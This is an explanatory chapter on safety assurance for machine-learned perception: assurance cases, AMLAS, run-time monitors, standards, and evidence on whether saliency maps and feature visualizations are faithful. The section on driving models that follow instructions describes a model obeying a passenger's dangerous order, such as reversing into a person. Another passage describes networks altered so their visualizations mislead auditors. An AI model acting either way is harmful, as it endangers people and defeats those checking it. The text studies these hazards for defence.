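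A structured argument from several kinds of evidence usually takes the form of an assurance case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that standards and regulations already require such cases for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control.

### An assurance case for the delivery vehicle

Engineers start with a top claim and divide it into sub-claims until they can support each one directly with evidence. They often draw the result as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used format, different shapes stand for claims, evidence, assumptions and the strategy for dividing a claim.

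For the delivery vehicle, the top claim might be that the obstacle detector is acceptably safe for deliveries on dry city streets at up to 50 km/h. A short case could support this claim with four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the detector misses at most 1 obstacle in 10,000, the risk of hitting someone is tolerable | Fault tree and braking calculations | The vehicle meets about ten obstacles an hour | On market days it meets fifty |
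| The detector misses at most 1 obstacle in 10,000 | 29,956 test encounters without a miss | The encounters are independent and match the delivery routes | Everyone in the recordings uses a painted crossing |
| The installed detector is the one that passed the test | Version records and repeat tests on the vehicle's computer | Nobody changes the network afterwards | The vehicle runs a compressed copy |
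| Conditions in service stay as they were in the test | Rain sensor trials and delivery logs | The sensor reacts before rain spoils the images | The operator moves deliveries to the evening |

The top claim depends on all four sub-claims. If an assessor gives each of them a 95% probability, the probability that all four are true could be as low as 80%. Removing all doubt about the miss rate would raise this minimum only to 85%.

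Visual inspection is most useful for the last column, because saliency maps can raise a doubt such as the one about painted crossings. The engineers can then settle it by counting how many people in the recordings cross elsewhere. Maps that highlight pedestrians would be weaker evidence against the doubt than this count, because they cover only the images that someone inspected.

### AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building such a case while developers build the network. Each of its six stages has its own activities, documents and reusable argument pattern with blanks to fill in. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

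The first stage, scoping, defines what the detector must do for the vehicle to be safe. In the example, it must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. At ten frames a second, the limit on false signs allows almost 360 false reports an hour, so the case also needs evidence that the rest of the vehicle does not act on isolated reports.

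The second stage turns these requirements into quantities that developers can measure. The example requires an average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and for signs that are damaged or partly hidden. Average precision is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of reported signs that are real) against recall (the share of real signs that the detector reports). A detector that finds the sign in 90% of frames and never reports a false one scores 0.90 and passes, even though it misses the sign in 10% of frames, twice as many as the first stage allows.

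Paterson and colleagues recognize that engineers have to justify this translation. However, part of their proposed check would show that any box that fails the metric also breaks the 1.2-metre limit, when safety requires the converse, that any box that breaks the limit also fails the metric.

The third stage concerns data, which should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, the images come from Germany, but the car will drive in Britain. They were also taken with a different camera, and too few show heavy rain. The developers remove foreign signs, argue that the cameras are comparable, and add synthetic rain. They also have to cover every viable combination of weather, lighting and sign condition, up to 1,728 in all.

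In the fourth stage, the developers train candidate networks, log the reasons for their own decisions, and choose the network with the best trade-off between misses and false alarms. Paterson and colleagues mention interpretability as a practical aim of this stage, alongside performance, robustness and reusability.

In the fifth stage, verification, the team tests the network on data that the developers have not seen. This data deliberately over-represents difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, so it cannot give a failure rate. The team can also use formal methods to find how much artificial fog the network tolerates. An illustrative graph shows performance falling below the requirement at a fog level of 0.5. Engineers must establish what 0.5 corresponds to in real weather before they can use this result.

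The last stage is deployment. If the car's computer stores the network's weights less precisely than the development computer did, the engineers repeat the verification on the car's hardware. They then monitor the network and its surroundings. Paterson and colleagues describe why monitoring matters for an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. Deployment revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed, in which the system correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue.

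AMLAS makes it easier to find the weak steps in an argument, but it does not supply the missing justification. Paterson and colleagues list three open questions: how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify data requirements on safety grounds, and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid. The developers of SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian braking system, applied AMLAS and found that its value depended on revising earlier stages.

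### The safe.trAIn argument

The German project safe.trAIn developed a safety argument for driverless trains that use learned perception. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) describes the argument's five parts: development processes suited to perception, redundancy, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring during operation.

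Even the target for the top claim is unsettled. The project considers a 1% probability of failure per demand appropriate. With two demands a day, as Gleirscher and colleagues assume for freight trains, this would be about one dangerous failure every 1,200 hours. Their tolerable rate is one every 10 million hours, more than 8,000 times stricter. Human performance is not a clear benchmark either. Thomas and Conrad cite an assumed human error rate of one per 1,000 hours, but they also cite research showing that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, because they have little chance to see an obstacle and react in time.

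They also identify gaps in the evidence about the network itself. In conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and check that their tests run all of that code. A network's weights don't correspond to requirements in this way, and a single random image can run most of the network's code. Thomas and Conrad propose dividing the operational design domain into many small domains, each with its own requirements, data and tests. Explanation methods could then identify which parts of the network contribute to meeting each requirement.

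Under this proposal, explanations would themselves be safety evidence. However, such tracing can be incomplete. The CoinRun network that Hilton and colleagues studied could detect saws in ways other than through the feature they identified, and a record that traced "detect saws" to that feature would have omitted the others.

Thomas and Conrad claim only that explanations would partly solve the tracing problem, and they know of no accepted way to measure how much of a network a test has covered. They expect a learned component on its own to reach the level of ordinary quality management, or perhaps an initial level of safety integrity. Most safety-critical uses need a higher level, which the rest of the system has to provide.

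### Monitors and fallback channels

A run-time monitor checks the learned component during operation and triggers a safe reaction if it finds a problem. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that monitors should be simple because they must be highly reliable themselves.

If the detector misses an obstacle with probability p, and the monitor catches a share c of these misses in time, the vehicle fails to react with probability

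p · (1 − c)

If a monitor caught 90% of the misses by the delivery vehicle's detector, the detector could miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 and the vehicle would still meet its limit of 1 in 10,000. Showing that the detector meets this weaker requirement takes 2,995 encounters without a miss, instead of 29,956.

But the engineers must also show that the monitor catches 90% of misses. For 95% confidence, it would have to catch 29 out of 29 misses, and a detector that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 needs about 29,000 encounters to produce that many. Testing the complete system would take about as long. The monitor shortens the test only if the engineers can produce realistic misses faster, for example in a simulator, or if the monitor is simple enough to verify in another way.

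Many monitors look for images that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues argue that engineers should instead judge monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions. An unfamiliar advertisement on a bus may be harmless, while the detector may miss a pedestrian in an ordinary dark coat. Unfamiliar objects can also go undetected because, as the National Academies explain, a network learns only the features needed for its training task, and these may not capture how a new object differs. A monitor that uses machine learning to check whether the vehicle is within its design domain will also make mistakes.

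The right reaction to an unfamiliar camera image depends on the vehicle. SMIRK does not brake when its monitor flags an image as unfamiliar, which may be acceptable with a driver at the wheel. The driverless delivery vehicle should slow down instead. At 50 km/h it needs 29 metres to stop and travels 7 metres in half a second, so a monitor that takes half a second has to start its check at least 36 metres from the obstacle. The National Academies similarly suggest that if a detector can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the vehicle should slow down as it approaches, which may give the detector a better view.

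A fallback channel, such as a laser scanner that can trigger the brakes on its own, also reduces how reliable the camera's network has to be, if the two do not miss the same obstacles. Monitors and fallbacks both add false alarms. If a monitor raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 encounters with an obstacle, a fleet of 100 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day and meeting ten obstacles an hour, would make ten needless stops a day.

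### Standards and regulators

Car safety standards treat different causes of harm separately. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but have inadequate perception, decision-making or specifications, such as a detector with no defect that misses a cyclist in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for AI. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes the ISO/PAS 8800 safety lifecycle as including identifying hazards from AI behaviour, validating data quality and coverage, and monitoring the system in operation. It does not list explanation, but developers could still use heatmaps as a development tool to find the weaknesses that ISO 21448 addresses.

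UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is based on the assurance case. According to the National Academies, it requires developers to support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning. Explanation pictures could therefore count as safety evidence, but only with an argument for why they support a particular claim. The National Academies expect interpretability, uncertainty estimates and run-time monitoring to become more important in verification because conventional code checks may not be enough for learned components.

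In aviation, explanation has a clearer role in helping the people who use a system. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a NASA talk on the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) first guidance for machine learning, Brat lists explainability separately from learning assurance, which covers how developers build and check the network. The second issue of EASA's guidance covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works together with them (Level 2).

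EASA proposed detailed specifications on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA presents them as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, one of which is that users must be able to interpret a system's output. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the main topics, and reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

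The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly writing a more detailed standard for aircraft equipment, ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives 31 December 2026. The standard centres on a development lifecycle, which *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* sets out. Explanation would most naturally serve developers in such a standard. Any standard that concentrates on the development process also faces the problem Littlewood identified, that there is little data linking careful development to a failure rate.

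Railway rules are less developed. Thomas and Conrad report that the software standard EN 50716 mentions AI but gives no guidance on when engineers may use it or how to certify it.

### Tidy arguments and weak evidence

An assurance case can look convincing simply because every claim has a document attached. Chen and colleagues cite the criticism that Goal Structuring Notation shows how an argument is organized but gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. Engineers also sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made. A case for the delivery vehicle could support the claim "The test data are representative" with a signed data report, and a reviewer might never learn that everyone in the recordings used a painted crossing.

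Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, tries to prevent this by making objections, called defeaters, part of the case. Developers have to look for reasons a claim might be false, and either refute each one or openly accept the remaining risk. The aim is "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion.

The framework also allows only five kinds of step in the argument. A step can make a claim more specific, replace it with an equivalent or more useful one, divide it into parts, support it with a calculation, or connect it to evidence. Side claims explain why a step is valid. For the delivery vehicle, the engineers would first replace "representative" with a claim they can check by counting, such as that the share of people who cross away from painted crossings is the same in the recordings as on the delivery routes, and then do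 the count.

Side claims also expose a gap in the table for the delivery vehicle. If the engineers divide the top claim into four sub-claims, they also have to claim that the four together are enough for safety. They are not enough, because none of them limits false alarms, so a detector could satisfy all four and still make the vehicle brake hard in front of a lorry.

Assurance 2.0 works only if somebody thinks of the right objection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias, measuring confidence and managing the remaining doubts are still problems for it. They propose a template that divides the work into requirements, verification and validation, and post-deployment. Each phase has six headings adapted from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. These headings make it harder to forget a whole topic, but engineers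 can still miss a specific hazard within one, such as low sun under "environment".

### Driving models that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models combine camera images with language, and produce both driving actions and text. Passengers can give these models instructions, which creates a new hazard. For example, a model might obey an instruction to reverse while someone is standing behind the car.

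In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) build an assurance case for SimLingo, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator. They identify nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing, and ask what could go wrong in each if SimLingo obeyed a dangerous instruction. They also extend the usual hazard analysis to safe instructions and their expected results. From this they derive two reusable argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones.

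The patterns help organize the problem, but some of the reasoning applies only in a simulator. Yu and colleagues argue that SimLingo should accept safe instructions partly because it would otherwise collect too many penalty points in CARLA's scoring system. A case for a real car would need a different reason, such as the danger of ignoring a passenger who asks it to stop.

Models like SimLingo can also explain their decisions in words. Yu and colleagues include this commentary among SimLingo's functions and write that it increases passengers' sense of safety. But a passenger can feel safe in a car that is about to make a mistake. Yu and colleagues leave argument patterns for explainability to future work.

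*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy, aimed mainly at generative AI, that includes "mechanistic" evidence as one of seven families, alongside empirical results, formal methods and operating data. However, the paper also states that the internal mechanisms of large networks cannot be interpreted in causal or mechanistic terms. If that is right, mechanistic evidence can't yet do much to support a safety case for a large driving model.

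The SimLingo case gives the structure of an argument but no failure rates to support it. To show with 95% confidence that SimLingo accepts no more than 1% of dangerous instructions in one driving situation, testers would need 299 independent instructions that represent what passengers might say, and SimLingo would have to reject them all. Repeating this for all nine situations would take 2,691 instructions.

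## Do the pictures show what the network computes?

Engineers who cite a saliency map in an assurance case assume that the map depends on the network it is supposed to explain. But a map can look right without depending on the network. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, will outline a bird in a photograph without using any network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that its output looks strikingly similar to the maps from some saliency methods. The delivery vehicle's engineers might see a pedestrian's outline in a map and conclude that the network had recognized her, when the outline would have appeared with any network.

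### Randomized weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The first destroys what a network has learned and checks whether its maps change. Starting at the output, they replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer until no trained weights remained, and computed new maps at each step. They also randomized single layers while keeping the trained weights in the others. If a map stays the same throughout, it can't help anyone debug the network, because it would look the same if the network had learned nothing.

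The second test trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it gives the assigned label for more than 95% of them. Such a network has memorized arbitrary answers, and on new images it does no better than guessing. If its maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't explain how the correctly trained network connects images with labels.

The gradient saliency map and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. This method calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its finer detail from guided backpropagation, also failed.

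Two other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. The other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual image. Randomizing just the top layers scrambled the signs of the values in both kinds of map, and the maps' rank correlation with the originals fell to zero almost at once. But the maps still looked much the same, and the shape of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. The large values stayed in similar places, partly because both methods multiply by the image itself. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate explanations even when the network was trained on shuffled labels.

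### Objections to the tests

A method can fail the weight test because of the images used. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture. An untrained network already responds to its strokes, and a trained network should too, so even a perfect method might produce similar maps for both. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one task, each picture combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation marked both halves for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

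The evidence consists of example maps, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes more broadly that these tests measure a combination of method, network and task, so the delivery vehicle's engineers would have to run the tests on their own detector and street scenes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts both tests to object detectors.

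Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the weight test rewards noise. One common measure of how similar two maps A and B are, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is zero and the factor is close to zero. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore pass with an excellent score.

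They also argue that a faithful map should often stay partly the same after randomization. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, whether trained or random, so the lake should be dark in both maps. In ResNet-34, which has connections that carry signals past some of its layers, the class scores before and after a layer was randomized were still clearly correlated, so the explanations should be similar too.

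Binder and colleagues compared the methods by replacing patches of an image with blurred copies and recording how the network's output changed. Guided backpropagation predicted these changes much better than the plain gradient did, although the gradient does better on the weight test.

This answers only some of the doubts about guided backpropagation. The argument about the lake applies when the lower layers are intact, but the maps also changed little when every layer was randomized. A method that mostly traces the edges of objects could do well in an occlusion test on ordinary photographs, where those edges usually matter, and still fail to reveal that a detector relies on something else. The painted stripes on the delivery vehicle have sharp edges, so such a method could highlight them whether or not the detector uses them.

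Neither group of critics disputes that a useful map must depend on the network, but their objections mean that passing the weight test is weak evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a transformer designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes. The maps changed substantially, and the paper takes this as a sign that the marked regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because random dots would also have changed.

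### Feature visualizations and photographs

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network processes a feature visualization the same way as the photographs it is meant to explain. They first showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show almost anything while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. This rules out relying on visualizations to audit a network from an untrusted supplier, but most developers have no reason to alter their own networks in this way.

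Their second experiment therefore used an ordinary image classifier, Inception-V1, without any alterations. They chose units in the last layer because each of these stands for a known class. If a synthetic image for "cat" shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity of two sets of activations with Spearman's rank correlation, s, and converted it to a scale:

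(s − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s compares the visualization with photographs of its own class, s_same compares photographs of the same class, and s_different compares photographs of different classes. For a visualization of the cat class, a value of 1 means that it resembles a cat photograph as closely as another cat photograph does, and 0 means that it is no closer than a photograph of an aeroplane.

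The value was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

Some mismatch is harmless, because a synthetic image can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. But Geirhos and colleagues expect a good visualization to match photographs in the middle and upper layers, where Olah and colleagues describe units that respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images.

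The experiment supports a slightly narrower conclusion, because it covers only the last layer of one network, and a correlation over the whole layer could be low even if the few units that matter most for cats agree. The synthetic image clearly reaches its high score largely by a different route from a photograph, but the network may still use some of the image's features when it processes photographs.

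### Two curves with the same ends

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that better optimization would not solve the problem. For a unit with activation f(x), a perfect visualization method would find the images that produce the lowest and highest activation, and the values f_min and f_max. Let Φ(f) denote these four results. A user wants to predict the unit's activation on some other image.

One prediction is always available, the midpoint between f_min and f_max. It is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem says that no prediction rule D based on Φ(f) can guarantee anything better. For every f in certain broad classes of function, the same class contains another function f′ with

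Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and max |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

where D(x) is the rule's prediction for input x. In words, f′ has the same minimum and maximum in the same places, but for some input the prediction is wrong by at least half the range.

Two curves on the interval from 0 to 1 show why:

f(x) = x¹⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

The curves f and g both rise throughout, from a minimum of 0 at x = 0 to a maximum of 1 at x = 1. But at x = 0.5, f is about 0.001 and g is about 0.999. Someone who knows only the endpoints could predict 0.5 and be wrong by almost 0.5 for either curve, and any other prediction would be worse for one of them. If f and g described two units whose strongest input is a pedestrian, the first unit would respond only to a nearly ideal pedestrian, while the second would respond to almost anything.

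The theorem covers neural networks in general, networks trained in the usual way to minimize error on data, piecewise linear functions, and increasing functions. A second theorem shows that, for all of these, the user can't even reliably tell whether the activation on a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

A function can be predicted from its minimum and maximum if it is constant, or if it is linear and has a single input, but these exceptions are of little use for images. Even a linear function of two inputs can't be predicted this way. For inputs between 0 and 1, 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their minimum at (0, 0) and their maximum at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.1. If the user knows that a function changes very slowly, they can at least use the minimum and maximum to tell which of the two a new activation is closer to.

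Defenders of feature visualization can reply that this is a worst case. The theorem proves that a misleading f′ exists, but it doesn't show how often training would produce one. Researchers also rarely rely on a single image. The varied images and real photographs that Olah and colleagues used provide more information than Φ(f).

This reply is sound, but the added confidence then comes from the network's measured activations on real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations for exploration, not confirmation, and always with other methods. They warn that even adding photographs may not make the result reliable, because someone can also manipulate a network to change which photographs activate a unit most.

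### The limits of attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a similar result for methods that divide a prediction among the parts of one input. It applies to methods with two properties that their supporters regard as strengths. The first is completeness, which requires the attributions Φ_j of all features to add up to the difference between the output for input x and the average output for a baseline X:

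Σ Φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The second property is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature must receive the attribution it would get on its own. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

The difficulty arises even with a single feature. Suppose two detectors use only the brightness of a painted stripe, and both score 0 at the baseline brightness of 0 and 0.2 at the actual brightness of 0.5. The first detector's score rises steadily with brightness, while the second's climbs to 0.4 at a brightness of 0.25 and is still falling when it reaches 0.2 at 0.5. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.2 in both cases, but making the stripe slightly brighter raises the first detector's score and lowers the second's. A feature can likewise have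 an attribution of zero even though the output is very sensitive to it.

The theorem extends this to many features and to any pair of behaviours near x that a user wants to tell apart, such as "the stripes matter" and "the stripes don't matter". Any test that relies only on the attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognizing the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognizing the first when it is present. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and the attribution guarantees nothing better.

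The proof assumes that features can vary continuously around x, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but linear models are not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

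The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient map, because that map is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. For larger changes, such as removing the stripes altogether, the gradient can fail as well.

As with feature visualization, the guarantee concerns the worst model in the class. To address this objection, Bilodeau and colleagues also examined an average case, using the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. They report that at x = 1 the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in at least a quarter of these models. That proportion depends on the baseline more than their statement of the result suggests. With n = 2 and a baseline split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the signs disagree for about 31% of the models. With the whole baseline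 at 0.8, which their stated condition also allows, they disagree for only about 2%.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images, then moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range to see how the output changed. On nearly every task, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Simpler methods, including the gradient, sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

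For images, however, each feature was a single pixel, and engineers usually want to know whether a region matters, such as the crossing. A map could be informative about regions even if it is useless for single pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) provides some theoretical support for this. It proves that attributions to individual features fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, but it has a positive result for groups of features.

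Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct method, which is to change the input and run the model. If L is the fastest rate at which the output can change with a feature, then n random trials within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials detect the effect with a probability of 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, and is about 20,000 for ten features. A computer running the detector on ten images a second would finish in just over half an hour. The engineers still have to decide which features to change, and a saliency map could help them choose.

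### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers use the same idea to compare maps. They call a map faithful if the parts it marks as important are the ones whose removal changes the output most. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tested this on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, here 196 of them. It blacked out the patches one by one, once from the most to the least important according to the map and once in the opposite order, and plotted the network's score each time. The measure is the difference between the areas under the two curves:

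faithfulness = area (least important first) − area (most important first)

A random order would give zero on average. The table shows the results for ImageNet and for a two-class set from PASCAL VOC, the collection that contained the tagged horses.

| Method | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| AGCAM | 0.37 | 0.43 |
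| BiCAM, the paper's own method | 0.38 | 0.46 |

All four methods predicted the effects of removing patches better than chance. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) likewise found that random maps scored worst on every measure of faithfulness it used, although it tested only images the network had classified correctly. These results are good evidence against reading the impossibility theorems as proof that all maps are uninformative. They also agree with the results of shifting the marked regions in the PilotNet experiment.

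Attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers, came last on both sets. Developers who display attention maps for driving models should therefore check whether other maps predict the model's behaviour better. However, blacking out patches produces images unlike any the network was trained on, so some of the drop in the score may come from the black squares themselves.

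A faithful map can explain a wrong answer about as well as a right one. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) measured eight attribution methods on models that answer questions about images. One of its tests reveals the parts of an image in order of importance and records how quickly support for the model's answer returns. On one data set, the best method scored 0.603 when the answer was correct and 0.591 when it was wrong. Even if engineers knew a map was faithful, they would still have to judge whether the evidence it marked was good.

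Different measures of faithfulness can also give very different impressions. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network and seven vision transformers, using 1,000 images. It used faithfulness correlation, which repeatedly alters a random set of pixels and checks how well the change in the output correlates with the total importance of those pixels in the map. The average scores were between −0.072 and 0.085, where 1 is perfect. No method consistently outperformed the others across the networks (p = 0.57).

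The way they ran the measure probably explains much of this. They altered only 224 of an image's 50,176 pixels at a time, 20 times per image. A correlation from 20 unrelated pairs of numbers typically strays from zero by about 0.23, and the scores for individual images varied by almost exactly that much. Nishankar and colleagues stress that their conclusion applies only to this standard configuration. Their result is a reason to distrust the measure, but it doesn't show that the maps are unfaithful.

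The results on localization are clearer. In the Pointing Game, a common test, a map scores a point if its brightest pixel lies inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on the convolutional network but only 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a simplified form of attention. A randomly placed point scored 0.61, because the boxes covered 59% of the average image. The methods' rankings on one network had an average correlation of only 0.35 with their rankings on another, across all pairs of networks. A method that works well on an older convolutional detector may therefore work badly on the transformer that replaces it.

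The boxes also make good scores too easy to get. When Nishankar and colleagues instead measured how much of each map fell within the object's exact outline, no method exceeded 0.60. On one transformer, Grad-CAM's score fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.51. A follow-up paper, *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), reports that the same bright spot, used for every image, can get a near-perfect score in the Pointing Game if the objects are large and central.

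The follow-up paper also describes a fault that is not visible in the maps. On five newer transformer designs, a simple extension of layer-wise relevance propagation produced shares that no longer added up to the network's score. The totals either fell to zero or came out several times too large, while the maps still highlighted the object. The paper proposes new rules that keep the total correct. Both papers report that Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT, but the cause is unsettled. The follow-up paper says the network has no final grid of features for Grad-CAM to use, whereas the earlier paper reports a check that found a 7 × 7 grid.

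Localization scores would not reliably measure faithfulness even if the outlines were exact. The Fisher vector classifier relied on a source tag to identify horses, so a faithful map would have marked the tag and scored badly for missing the horse. A map that always marked the most prominent animal would have scored well without revealing that the classifier relied on the tag.

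## Do people find faults by looking?

A faithful saliency map marks the cue a network relied on, but somebody still has to notice the cue and realize it is the wrong one. This can be difficult even for people looking for faults. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, overlooked the blue bands in the aeroplane photographs when they checked the heatmaps by hand.

To measure how often people find faults, researchers need networks whose faults they already know, usually because they planted them. They can then show explanations of these networks to people who don't know the faults, and compare their judgments with guessing or with the judgments of people who saw no explanation.

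### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognize dog breeds. Some networks were sound and others relied on a planted shortcut, such as a small text tag. Adding the shortcut to pictures of other breeds made a defective network choose one particular breed more than 85% of the time.

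Researchers asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other.

The study compared three kinds of explanation with a control condition that showed only the network's predictions. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept, such as floppy ears, that the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by how much each affected the network's error on a new image. The table gives the median ratings.

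| Explanation | No warning, sound network | No warning, defective network | Warning, sound network | Warning, defective network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only TCAV led participants to clearly reject a defective network, and only when they had received a warning. Among participants who received no warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV were of some use, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale and would be unlikely to stop a release. A one-point difference is also weak evidence, because participants who received a warning but no explanation rated the defective network one point higher than the sound one.

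TCAV depends on someone knowing what to look for, because they have to choose the concept and collect pictures of it. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that cuts images into segments and proposes these as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested, and it did not work for the other two shortcuts, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

They then measured how closely saliency maps resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. For the gradient method on dog pictures with a tag, the similarity was 0.71 for defective networks and 0.76 for sound ones, where 1 means identical. Someone who saw a bright tag in the map of a sound network would have raised a false alarm. With the blurred background, the maps resembled the ideal map only weakly (0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and tasks), even though the networks relied on the blur.

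*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) partly disagrees, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. But a person may not notice the differences that a computer can measure between the explanations of sound and defective networks, especially an engineer who has no second network for comparison.

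### Predicting a unit's response

If feature visualizations show what activates a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to a changed photograph. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with 323 crowdworkers in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. To make the task as clear as possible, the researchers placed one patch where it reduced the activation the most and the other where it reduced it the least.

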